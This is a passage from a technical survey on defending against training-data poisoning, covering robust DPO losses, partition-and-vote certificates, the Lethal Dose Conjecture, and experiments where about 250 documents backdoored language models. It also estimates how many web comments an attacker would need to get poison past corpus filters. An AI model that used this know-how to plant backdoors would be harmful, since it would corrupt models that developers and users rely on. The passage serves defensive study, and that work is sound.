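Here π is the model's probability of a response, π₀ is that probability before this training, and τ is a scale that the user chooses. DPO treats 1/(1 + e^(−h)) as the probability that a person would prefer the response labeled as preferred. The loss for the pair is ℓ(h) = ln(1 + e^(−h)), which falls as the margin h grows.

Suppose that each label has the same probability α of being flipped, whatever the responses contain. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this with the loss

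[(1 − β)ℓ(h) − βℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2β)

If β equals α, the average over random flips equals the loss on the clean labels. With probability 1 − α, the label is right and the numerator is (1 − α)ℓ(h) − αℓ(−h). With probability α, the label is wrong, so the margin changes sign and the numerator is (1 − α)ℓ(−h) − αℓ(h). The ℓ(−h) terms cancel in the average, leaving (1 − 2α)ℓ(h), and dividing by the denominator, 1 − 2α, gives ℓ(h).

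If β is wrong, the average is instead

[(1 − α − β)ℓ(h) + (α − β)ℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2β)

When β is too low, some weight remains on the reversed preference, so the model learns preferences that are too weak. When β is too high, that weight is negative and the learned preferences are too strong.

The table shows what the model would learn with many labels for each pair and α = 10%. If 90% of people prefer one response, flips reduce the observed share to 82%. If 60% prefer it, the observed share is 58%. The last column is for a milder loss, (1 − β)ℓ(h) + βℓ(−h), which Eric Mitchell, a co-inventor of DPO, proposed in 2023.

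| β | Corrected loss, true share 90% | Corrected loss, true share 60% | Milder loss, true share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 58% | 82% |
| 10% | 90% | 60% | 76% |
| 15% | 96% | 61% | 72% |
| 20% | No finite answer | 63% | 69% |

At β = 20%, minimizing the corrected loss for the first pair would require a share above 100%. The model can keep reducing the loss by making the margin larger, so training keeps pushing it further from where it started. The milder loss avoids this but doesn't undo the flips. It makes the learned preference even weaker, which is a safer mistake if the user has to guess β.

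In this example the model still ranks the two responses correctly at every β below one half. The corrected loss also multiplies random errors by 1/(1 − 2β). Compensating for this takes about 1.6 times as many labels at β = 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. In practice most pairs have only one label, so a flexible model can increase the margin indefinitely even at the correct β, unless something such as early stopping prevents it.

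As with other poisoned data, the labels alone don't determine α. The observed share of 82% would also fit a true share of 100% with 18% flips. The user could ask trusted people to relabel a sample, but would also need to separate flips from honest disagreement.

The correction also depends on the flips being random. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pairs concern one subject and an attacker flips all 100, so the overall flip rate is 1%. If 90% of people prefer one kind of response on that subject, 10% of the flipped labels favor it. Setting β to the correct overall rate of 1% lowers the learned share from 10% to about 9%, slightly further from the true 90%, and setting it to 5% lowers the share to about 6%.

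## Splitting the data and voting

The methods so far need an assumed amount of corruption, or a substitute such as the function f, before they can guarantee anything. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), instead trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. For each prediction, it reports how many samples an adversary could insert or delete without changing the result. It works as follows:

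1. Assign each training sample to one of k parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the sample itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
2. Train one model on each part, with the samples in sorted order and a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed list.

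The rule in step 1 depends only on the sample itself, so inserting or deleting a sample changes one part and therefore at most one vote. If the rule used the sample's position in the dataset, inserting one image at the front would move all the others into different parts.

Suppose that 50 models vote 35 to 15 for "cat" over "dog". Each inserted sample can switch at most one vote, which narrows the gap by two, so ten insertions can produce a 25–25 tie. Ties go to whichever label comes first in the list, so the prediction withstands ten insertions if "cat" is listed first and nine if "dog" is. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting one sample and inserting another, possibly in a different part.

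This number is called a certificate. It requires no assumption about what the poison looks like, and it holds even if the training data are already poisoned. If the attacker inserted no more samples than this number, the prediction is the same as it would have been without them. But the certificate doesn't measure how many samples the attacker inserted.

A large certificate can be misleading. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in all 50 models, the trigger produces a 50 to 0 vote for the attacker's answer, with a certificate of about 25. The certificate is correct even though the answer is the attacker's, because removing 25 poisoned samples would not change the answer.

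### The number of parts takes the place of β

With k models, a certificate can never exceed k/2, so withstanding a given number of insertions requires at least twice as many models. For insertions equal to 1% of 50,000 images, that is 1,000 models with 50 images each. The user therefore chooses k for much the same reasons as β, and a higher k leaves less data for each model.

The table gives Levine and Feizi's original results for handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still had a correct, certified prediction.

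| Dataset | Models (k) | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

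Digits are easy enough that a model trained on 20 examples is right about half the time, and voting corrects most of the mistakes. On CIFAR-10, increasing k from 50 to 250 raises the largest possible certificate from 25 to 125, but the median certificate falls from 9 to 5 because the models agree less often. Setting k too high can therefore reduce both accuracy and protection.

The results are much better if the adversary can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate, and for half of the test images it withstood 392 changed labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar improvement for networks of linked records. Splitting the labels among 100 models reduced accuracy to just over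 20%, and a method that also learned from unlabelled records restored it to between 70% and 80%. This improvement doesn't carry over to pretraining, because there the attacker writes the whole document.

### Larger certificates from the same data

The certificate assumes that every poisoned sample turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces a less pessimistic count. The method splits the data into kd small parts and gives each part to d of kd models, so each model still trains on about 1/k of the data. A poisoned sample now reaches d models, but the adversary gains nothing from any that already vote for the runner-up.

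If every group of d models that shares a part also splits 70% to 30% in the 35-to-15 example, each poisoned sample reduces the margin by 1.4/50 instead of 2/50, and the prediction withstands 14 insertions instead of 10. This is the best case, since an adversary would target the groups with the most votes to switch. In tests on the same three datasets, the share of images with a correct and certified prediction rose by up to 3.05, 3.87 and 4.77 percentage points with no loss of accuracy, but the method trains d times as many models.

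*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the votes for losing classes. If 20 of 50 models choose "cat", 14 choose "dog" and 16 choose something else, "cat" leads "dog" by only 6 votes. In a second round, every model chooses between "cat" and "dog". If 12 of the 16 models that chose something else prefer "cat", its lead grows to 14. The certificate must also allow for an adversary who interferes with the first round. With extra training for the individual models, the method still certified a share of images up to 27 percentage points higher than Finite Aggregation did.

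### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Let n be the number of clean samples that the most efficient learner needs to predict a particular input correctly. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that no defence can withstand more than about N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N. If N is 50,000 and n is 500, the limit is about 100 samples, or 0.2% of the data, up to an unknown constant factor. More data would raise the number of poisoned samples that can be withstood, but the fraction would stay near 1/n.

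Intuitively, a learner needs about 500 samples to learn the task, and with 100 poisoned samples among 50,000, a random 500 will contain one on average. Voting comes close to this limit. The user can split the data into 100 parts of 500 and train a model on each, which allows a certificate of up to 50 poisoned samples. If 70% of the models predict the right class and 30% predict the same wrong one, the certificate is about 20.

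So if the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns from as little data as possible. To improve the models, Wang and colleagues trained them on varied copies of their images. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of poisoned samples the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB.

They prove matching limits for two artificial tasks, but the general claim is unproven. In one task, the learner has to memorise a separate label for each of m unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of m samples before a particular input is likely to appear, and only about N/m of the N training samples concern that input, so an adversary can control the answer by replacing those samples. In the other, the inputs already form perfect groups and the learner only has to match each group to its label. For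 classes that follow Gaussian distributions, they prove a lower bound on n and show that an attack can succeed when the number of poisoned samples is about N divided by that bound.

It also seems too pessimistic when genuine labels are noisy. Suppose 51% of the genuine labels for an input are A and 49% are B, and the learner has to find the more common one. The majority of about 6,800 labels is right 95% of the time, so N/n is about 7 for 50,000 labels. But those 50,000 would contain about 25,500 As and 24,500 Bs, so an adversary would have to insert about 1,000 Bs to change the majority. The ratio between 1,000 and 7 would be even larger if the labels were closer to an even split, so no constant factor can account for the difference.

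The conjecture is also about changing one chosen prediction. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the effect of attacks that try to reduce accuracy in general. A backdoor is closer to the memorisation task, because genuine text may almost never contain the trigger, so a model can learn most of what it knows about the trigger from a few poisoned documents.

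### Limiting the time instead of the number

An attacker who can publish one poisoned page can often publish thousands, so a limit on the number of poisoned samples may offer little protection. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead limits an attack's earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is the time from its first poisoned sample to its last. Within those limits, the attacker may poison any number of samples.

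Their defence trains a new model on each period's data, such as each month's, and takes a vote among the most recent models. If the latest 24 monthly models all agree, an attack that began in the last 11 months cannot change the result, because at least 13 of the models, a majority, are older than the attack. Most developers already retrain regularly, so keeping the old models requires little extra training.

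Wang and Feizi tested this by classifying 191,939 news headlines into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizeable share of predictions withstood attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was only about 54% even without voting, partly because the news changes so much from month to month.

The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot give their samples dates outside the attack period. The owner of a website can put any publication date on a page, so the date when a crawler first saw the text is safer. Instead of β, the user must assume a maximum earliness or duration for the attack. This limit may be easier to judge than a number of documents, but someone who publishes poisoned pages for several years could affect most of the models.

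### Whether this can work for language models

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. They split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about a billion parameters on each. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, the certificate was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is almost the maximum. But running the 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

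Longer answers are harder to certify because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If poison changes one token, the models continue from a different text, and their votes on the original later tokens no longer apply. The models can vote on every token, which means waiting for all of them each time. They can instead vote on whole phrases, but they may then split their votes among different wordings of the same answer.

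In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split human preference data among 20 copies of a model. With simple voting on each token, the certificate against a single change covered only about the first six tokens of an answer on average. Against nine changes, it covered an average of half a token.

Voting did much better against an actual attack than its certificates guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate from 20 models could cover. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model but at most 5.73% against the vote.

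Splitting the data does not always require running many models in the final system. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune one model on each supplier's data, use the behaviour these models share to write new training answers, and then train a single model on those answers. In one version, each token's score is the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, so one supplier cannot raise the score alone. In their tests, the final model kept most of the benefit of combining the models. Splitting by supplier also helps when one supplier corrupts all of their data, which would exceed any realistic limit on the number of poisoned examples. However, the method assumes that more suppliers teach the useful behaviour than any one harmful behaviour, and an attacker on the open web could break this assumption by posing as many suppliers.

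Fine-tuning suits voting because the pretrained model already has most of the necessary skills, so each copy needs few examples. But all the copies start from the same pretrained model. If it has a backdoor, they can all inherit it, and the vote would not remove it.

To protect pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain the voting models separately. A certificate against 500 poisoned documents needs at least 1,000 models, each trained on 0.1% of the corpus, or 100,000 documents if the corpus has 100 million. Total training compute need not rise, because each document goes to only one model, but every answer would require running all 1,000. Each model would also be far less capable than one trained on the whole corpus. Voting can correct scattered mistakes, as it did for handwritten digits, but it can't supply a skill that almost none of the models has learned.

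A vote among about ten models is more plausible, although it could certify against at most five poisoned documents. The certificate assumes that a single poisoned document can control a model. If control takes a few hundred, as experiments on language models suggest, an attacker would need to plant that many in at least five of the ten parts. This would make the attack roughly five times as large, but each model would still train on only a tenth of the corpus. There appears to be no published test of voting among separately pretrained language models, so both the protection and the loss of capability are uncertain.

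## Estimating how much poison could reach a pretraining corpus

A developer who filters a pretraining corpus has to assume some amount of poison. To choose that amount, it helps to estimate how many poisoned documents are enough to do harm and how many an attacker could get into the corpus. Until recently, researchers mostly gave the harmful amount as a percentage of the training data. For backdoors at least, experiments since 2025 suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage, and that a very small number can be enough.

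### The same 250 documents in larger and larger corpora

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

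The backdoor was a simple one, often called denial of service, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. Success was measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger means the text has noticeably broken down. The increase passed 200 at every model and corpus size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

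The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard 12-billion-token corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's corpus. The poisoned fraction fell more than twentyfold while the number of poisoned documents stayed the same. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

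The extra clean text probably doesn't dilute the poison, because it almost never contains the trigger, as in the comparison with memorisation under the Lethal Dose Conjecture.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. To save computing, they started from a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. The attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of samples that training processes together. A few hundred documents scattered over a whole corpus are unlikely to be concentrated in this way.

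Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. In one experiment, the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and about 34 in the larger one, though they warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switch backdoor, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

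The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that number ranged from 20 to 90 across the rates tested. So "near-constant" means constant for a given behaviour and training method, and a developer can't assume the same number applies to every model.

There are other reasons not to treat 250 as a universal threshold. The experiment tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the minimum may be lower. Developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens, at least ten times more than the largest corpus in the experiment, and often on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. No one appears to have independently repeated the full experiment.

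It is also unclear how much of the effect would survive in a finished product. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues then simulated safety training with examples that answered German questions in English. These examples reduced the backdoor's success rate nearly to zero in Pythia, and about 100 of them reduced it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they directly countered the planted behaviour, which is easier than removing an unknown backdoor.

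### Earlier results in percentages

Earlier studies usually assumed a fixed poisoned share. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poison. They then applied ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a helpful and harmless assistant. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards: denial of service, repeating private text from the prompt, and a preference for one product or false fact over another. The fourth, a trigger meant to switch off safety training, did not persist. Denial of service persisted even when poison made up 0.001% of the data.

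Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment can't show whether an attack needs a fixed percentage of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. If it needs a fixed percentage, attacks get harder as corpora grow. In a 10-trillion-token corpus, 0.001% is 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. In Zhang and colleagues' corpus, it is a million tokens, or about 600 such documents. That is not far from Souly and colleagues' 250, especially since the effect that Zhang and colleagues measured also had to survive post-training.

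Larger models may also learn from fewer poisoned examples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% (100) were harmful. In most model families, larger models learned the harmful behaviour more readily, although Gemma-2 probably showed the opposite trend. For a backdoor that inserts insecure code, the evidence was only suggestive.

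This could partly explain why the number stayed constant. In the main pretraining experiment, the larger models also had larger corpora, so the extra clean data might have weakened the poison while the extra parameters made the model learn it faster. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues trained the 600-million-parameter model on anywhere from 6 billion to 24 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents were enough throughout.

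### A harder behaviour took more

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poison could teach a model a more complicated behaviour, running an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned each into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. All the post-training data were clean.

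The finished agent made 32 attempts at each prompt, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt contained the command. The table shows results for one kind of trigger, a rare string.

| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share of corpus | Prompts with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
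| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

With 250 documents the attack never worked, and it also failed in three more runs with a different trigger. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual attempts. So the figure of 250 does not apply to every behaviour, at least after full post-training.

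The table doesn't show whether the count or the share decides the outcome. Each row is a single run, and when Hu and colleagues trained the largest model three times with poison at 0.1% of the corpus, success ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Chance could easily explain why 50,000 documents had a lower success rate than 2,500 in that model.

Document length also complicates the comparison. The documents in this experiment averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the denial-of-service experiment, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much text, and it took 2,500 to reach a similar number of tokens. No experiment here varies only document length, so a developer should record the assumed length along with the assumed number.

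The type of trigger made an even larger difference. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, the average success rate for the largest model was 10.5% with the rare string but 92.7% with an ordinary kind of file path. In both cases success rose with model size. An amount of poison that is harmless today may therefore be harmful in a larger model or with a better-designed attack, and a developer can't know beforehand which design an attacker will use.

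### Beliefs and general quality

A change in a model's general beliefs seems likely to depend on the proportion of poisoned text, because a real subject, unlike a rare trigger, also appears in clean text, which can contradict the poison. An experiment in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check of this.

The researchers planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training corpora of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They used new questions to measure how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company. The table compares two models before post-training. The poisoned token counts are calculated from the size of each corpus.

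| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Share of corpus | Shift towards the attacker's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 28 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 points |

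With about 270,000 poisoned tokens, the shift was around 10 points in both models, although the poison's share of the corpus differed tenfold between them. With about 2.7 million, it was around 18 points in both, and the effect levelled off near 20. Somewhat surprisingly, even this change in belief followed the amount of poison more closely than its share of the corpus.

The comparison is limited because the models differ in size, and larger models may learn faster. The corpora may also have contained little genuine text that compares these companies directly. If millions of pages discussed a subject, an attacker would probably need more poison to outweigh them. The relevant fraction would then be the poisoned share of text on that subject, and the size of the rest of the corpus would matter little.

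Most of the shift disappeared after the models learned to follow instructions. In the largest model, 2 to 3 points remained whether the poison was 0.001% or 0.1% of the corpus. The effect also faded more in larger models, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their agent. Zhang and colleagues found a lasting change in belief in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but reported it only for the larger fraction, 0.1%.

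The proportion of poison matters more clearly for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models that were identical except for random poison in one model's data, and measured how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text. In their paper, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, they report that the relative rise in perplexity was roughly Cα^a, where α is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

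If the training problem is smooth, we would expect the exponent a to be 2. A small poisoned share α moves the parameters away from their best values by a distance proportional to α, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that distance. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples in the clean data are the cause.

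If the exponent is positive, the same amount of poison does less damage in a larger corpus. A percentage is therefore a reasonable way to describe an attack on overall quality, or low-quality text that wasn't intended as an attack. Halder and colleagues used larger poisoned shares than the backdoor experiments and compared models at equal corpus size, so they did not directly test a fixed number of poisoned documents in corpora of different sizes.

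### From a web page to the training corpus

Developers discard much of what they collect from the web, so publishing a poisoned page does not guarantee that any model will train on it. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted in public comments would reach a pretraining corpus. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, for comment sections. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments in their own copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the processing steps of Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

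| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All of these | 0.13% |

Each percentage applies to what passed the previous stage. The last three multiply to about 5.5%, so the share of attempted pages that reach the corpus is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would need on average 250/0.0013, or about 190,000, attempted pages. Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated posting.

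Most of those attempts would be on pages that don't accept comments. If an attacker chose only pages with comment sections, about 4% of attempts would succeed, and placing 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 attempts. A defender who multiplies the number of comments they suspect were posted by 0.13% would underestimate the amount of poison by a factor of about 30.

The comments in this estimate averaged only 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, and each sat inside a page of other text. If the harm depends on the amount of poisoned text, matching the 250 long documents in the pretraining experiment would take about 8,400 surviving pages, or more than six million attempts at the 0.13% rate. If it depends on the number of separate documents, 250 surviving pages would be enough to match them, which would take about 190,000 attempts. The evidence so far doesn't show which is correct.

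Graf and colleagues point out that their method may overestimate how many pages are open to attack, because a saved copy of a page does not show what spam protection the website uses. The figures also come from one archive and one set of filters, and other developers may collect different pages and filter them more or less strictly.

The filters operate on whole pages and were not designed to find poison. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with planted comments. A poisoned comment is therefore more likely to pass if the rest of the page is of high quality.

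The chance of inclusion varies widely by source. The estimate for advertisements was effectively zero, because the crawler's saved copy of a page does not include their text. The chance also depends on the kind of harm. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed the denial-of-service poison but kept about two thirds of the planted claims about companies.

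Earlier work looked at a single source, Wikipedia. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated (conservatively, in their view) that an attacker could modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers use. Souly and colleagues convert this to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open corpus that preceded Dolma 3. But Graf and colleagues report that all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the documents.

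These percentages differ by a factor of about 60, partly because one is a share of tokens and the other a share of documents, and partly because the corpora have different contents. The number of articles varies much less. English Wikipedia has roughly seven million, and 6.5% of them is about 450,000, far more than 250.

### Why to assume a number for each source

For backdoors and other targeted harm, it is therefore better to assume a number of poisoned documents than a percentage of the corpus. A percentage taken from one corpus can be far too high or too low for another. Applying the 0.0035% from the 12-billion-token experiment to 260 billion tokens gives about 5,400 documents of the same length, when 250 were enough. Applying the 0.00016% from the largest experiment to 12 billion tokens gives about 11 documents, when even 100 failed.

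The amount of poison should be estimated separately for each source because attackers have very different access to each. Consider a corpus of 100 million documents, half from the open web and half from licensed books and newspapers. If the developer assumes that an attacker might post 100,000 comments on suitable web pages and that about 4% would survive into the corpus, the estimate for the web half is 4,000 poisoned documents. For the licensed half, where publishers control every text, the estimate might be close to zero.

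Suppose the developer doubles the corpus by adding more licensed books. The attacker can't place any more poison than before, but an assumed poisoning fraction of 0.004% would now imply 8,000 poisoned documents instead of 4,000. If the developer instead adds more of the open web, the attacker can probably place more poison, because the crawler will reach more pages that carry the attacker's text. The number of documents needed for a simple backdoor stays about the same, so the larger web corpus is easier to attack.

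If a method requires an assumed fraction, the developer can add up the number of documents an attacker could place through each source and divide the total by the size of the corpus. For example, 4,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million give β = 0.004%. Dividing only at the end keeps β based on what an attacker could place. The number of documents that would be enough for harm instead indicates how many poisoned documents a filter can miss without allowing harm.

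## From an assumed number of poisoned documents to a filter cut-off

A developer who has estimated how many poisoned documents an attacker could place, and how many would be enough to do harm, can work out how good a filter has to be. Let m be the number of poisoned documents in the corpus and m* the smallest number that produces the harmful behaviour. A filter with recall r misses m(1 − r) of them, so it prevents the harm if

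m(1 − r) < m*, which is the same as r > 1 − m*/m

The denial-of-service backdoor worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, so m* for that attack lies between the two. The table gives the recall that a filter must exceed if m* is 100 and if it is 250. The second row uses the earlier estimate of 4,000 documents planted through web comments.

| Poisoned documents (m) | Recall needed if m* = 250 | Recall needed if m* = 100 |
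|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 4,000 | 93.75% | 97.5% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

The filter can miss the same number of poisoned documents in every row, so if there are ten times as many poisoned documents, the share of them it can miss is a tenth as large. The size of the corpus doesn't affect this share.

Since m is unknown, the developer has to use the assumed number. A small margin also helps, because a filter with a recall of exactly 97.5% would miss 250 of 10,000 poisoned documents on average, and would often miss more. If the filter catches or misses each document independently, a recall of 97.8% keeps the number missed below 250 about 98% of the time.

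It is optimistic to assume that a filter catches each poisoned document independently, because one attacker's documents tend to resemble one another. The filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none, so the condition has to hold for each attack separately. A hundred unrelated attacks of 100 documents each add up to 10,000 documents, but none of them reaches 250. A filter that catches all 9,000 documents from one attack and misses all 1,000 from another has 90% recall overall, but the second attack still succeeds.

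### Why a filter discards far more than the assumed fraction

Suppose 1,000 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It removes 750 poisoned documents and about 500,000 clean ones, or 667 clean documents for each poisoned one. The removal fraction is 0.5%, which is 500 times α.

In general, the removal fraction is αr + (1 − α)f, where f is the false-positive rate. When α is this small, the removal fraction is almost equal to f. With 10,000 poisoned documents in the corpus, the same filter would remove about 507,000 documents instead of 501,000, so the removal fraction is of little use for estimating how many documents were poisoned.

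*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same base-rate effect in the document collections that chatbots search for answers. When attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber true detections unless the false-positive rate is extremely low. In the example above, that rate would have to be below 0.00075%.

The paper recommends treating flagged documents as candidates for a further check. At one minute each, a person would need about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work, to check the 500,000 flagged documents. An automated check would be faster, but any poisoned document it clears goes back into the corpus. If it detects 90% of the poisoned documents that the first filter flagged, overall recall drops from 75% to 67.5%, and 325 poisoned documents remain. For overall recall to exceed 75%, the first filter would need a recall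 above 83.3%.

The assumed number affects the removal fraction indirectly, because assuming more poison requires higher recall and therefore a lower cut-off, which removes more documents. Suppose that suspicion scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and that their mean is 0 for clean documents and 3.25 for poisoned ones. A cut-off of 2.58 then gives the filter just described. The table shows the cut-off required as the assumed number of poisoned documents increases, with m* = 250.

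| Assumed poisoned documents | Recall needed | Cut-off | False-positive rate | Clean documents discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 2.58 | 0.5% | 0.5 million |
| 4,000 | 93.75% | 1.72 | 4.3% | 4.3 million |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 1.29 | 9.8% | 9.8 million |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 0.44 | 33% | 33 million |

To find each cut-off, the developer divides m* by the assumed number of poisoned documents, which gives the share of poison that the filter may miss, and sets the cut-off so that this share of the poison scores falls below it. This requires examples of poison on which to measure recall. Real scores need not be Gaussian, and the losses could be smaller or larger than these. Whatever the shape of the scores, removing the last few per cent of the poison usually sacrifices the most clean text per poisoned document, because those documents score most like clean text.

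### Removing a multiple of the assumed fraction

A common alternative is to rank the data by suspicion and remove a fixed multiple of the assumed amount of poison. The best-known version comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers. Their attacker takes images of one kind, such as planes, adds a small mark to each and labels them as another kind, such as birds. The defence works as follows:

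1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, take the vector of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for each image, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most, and score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and train again.

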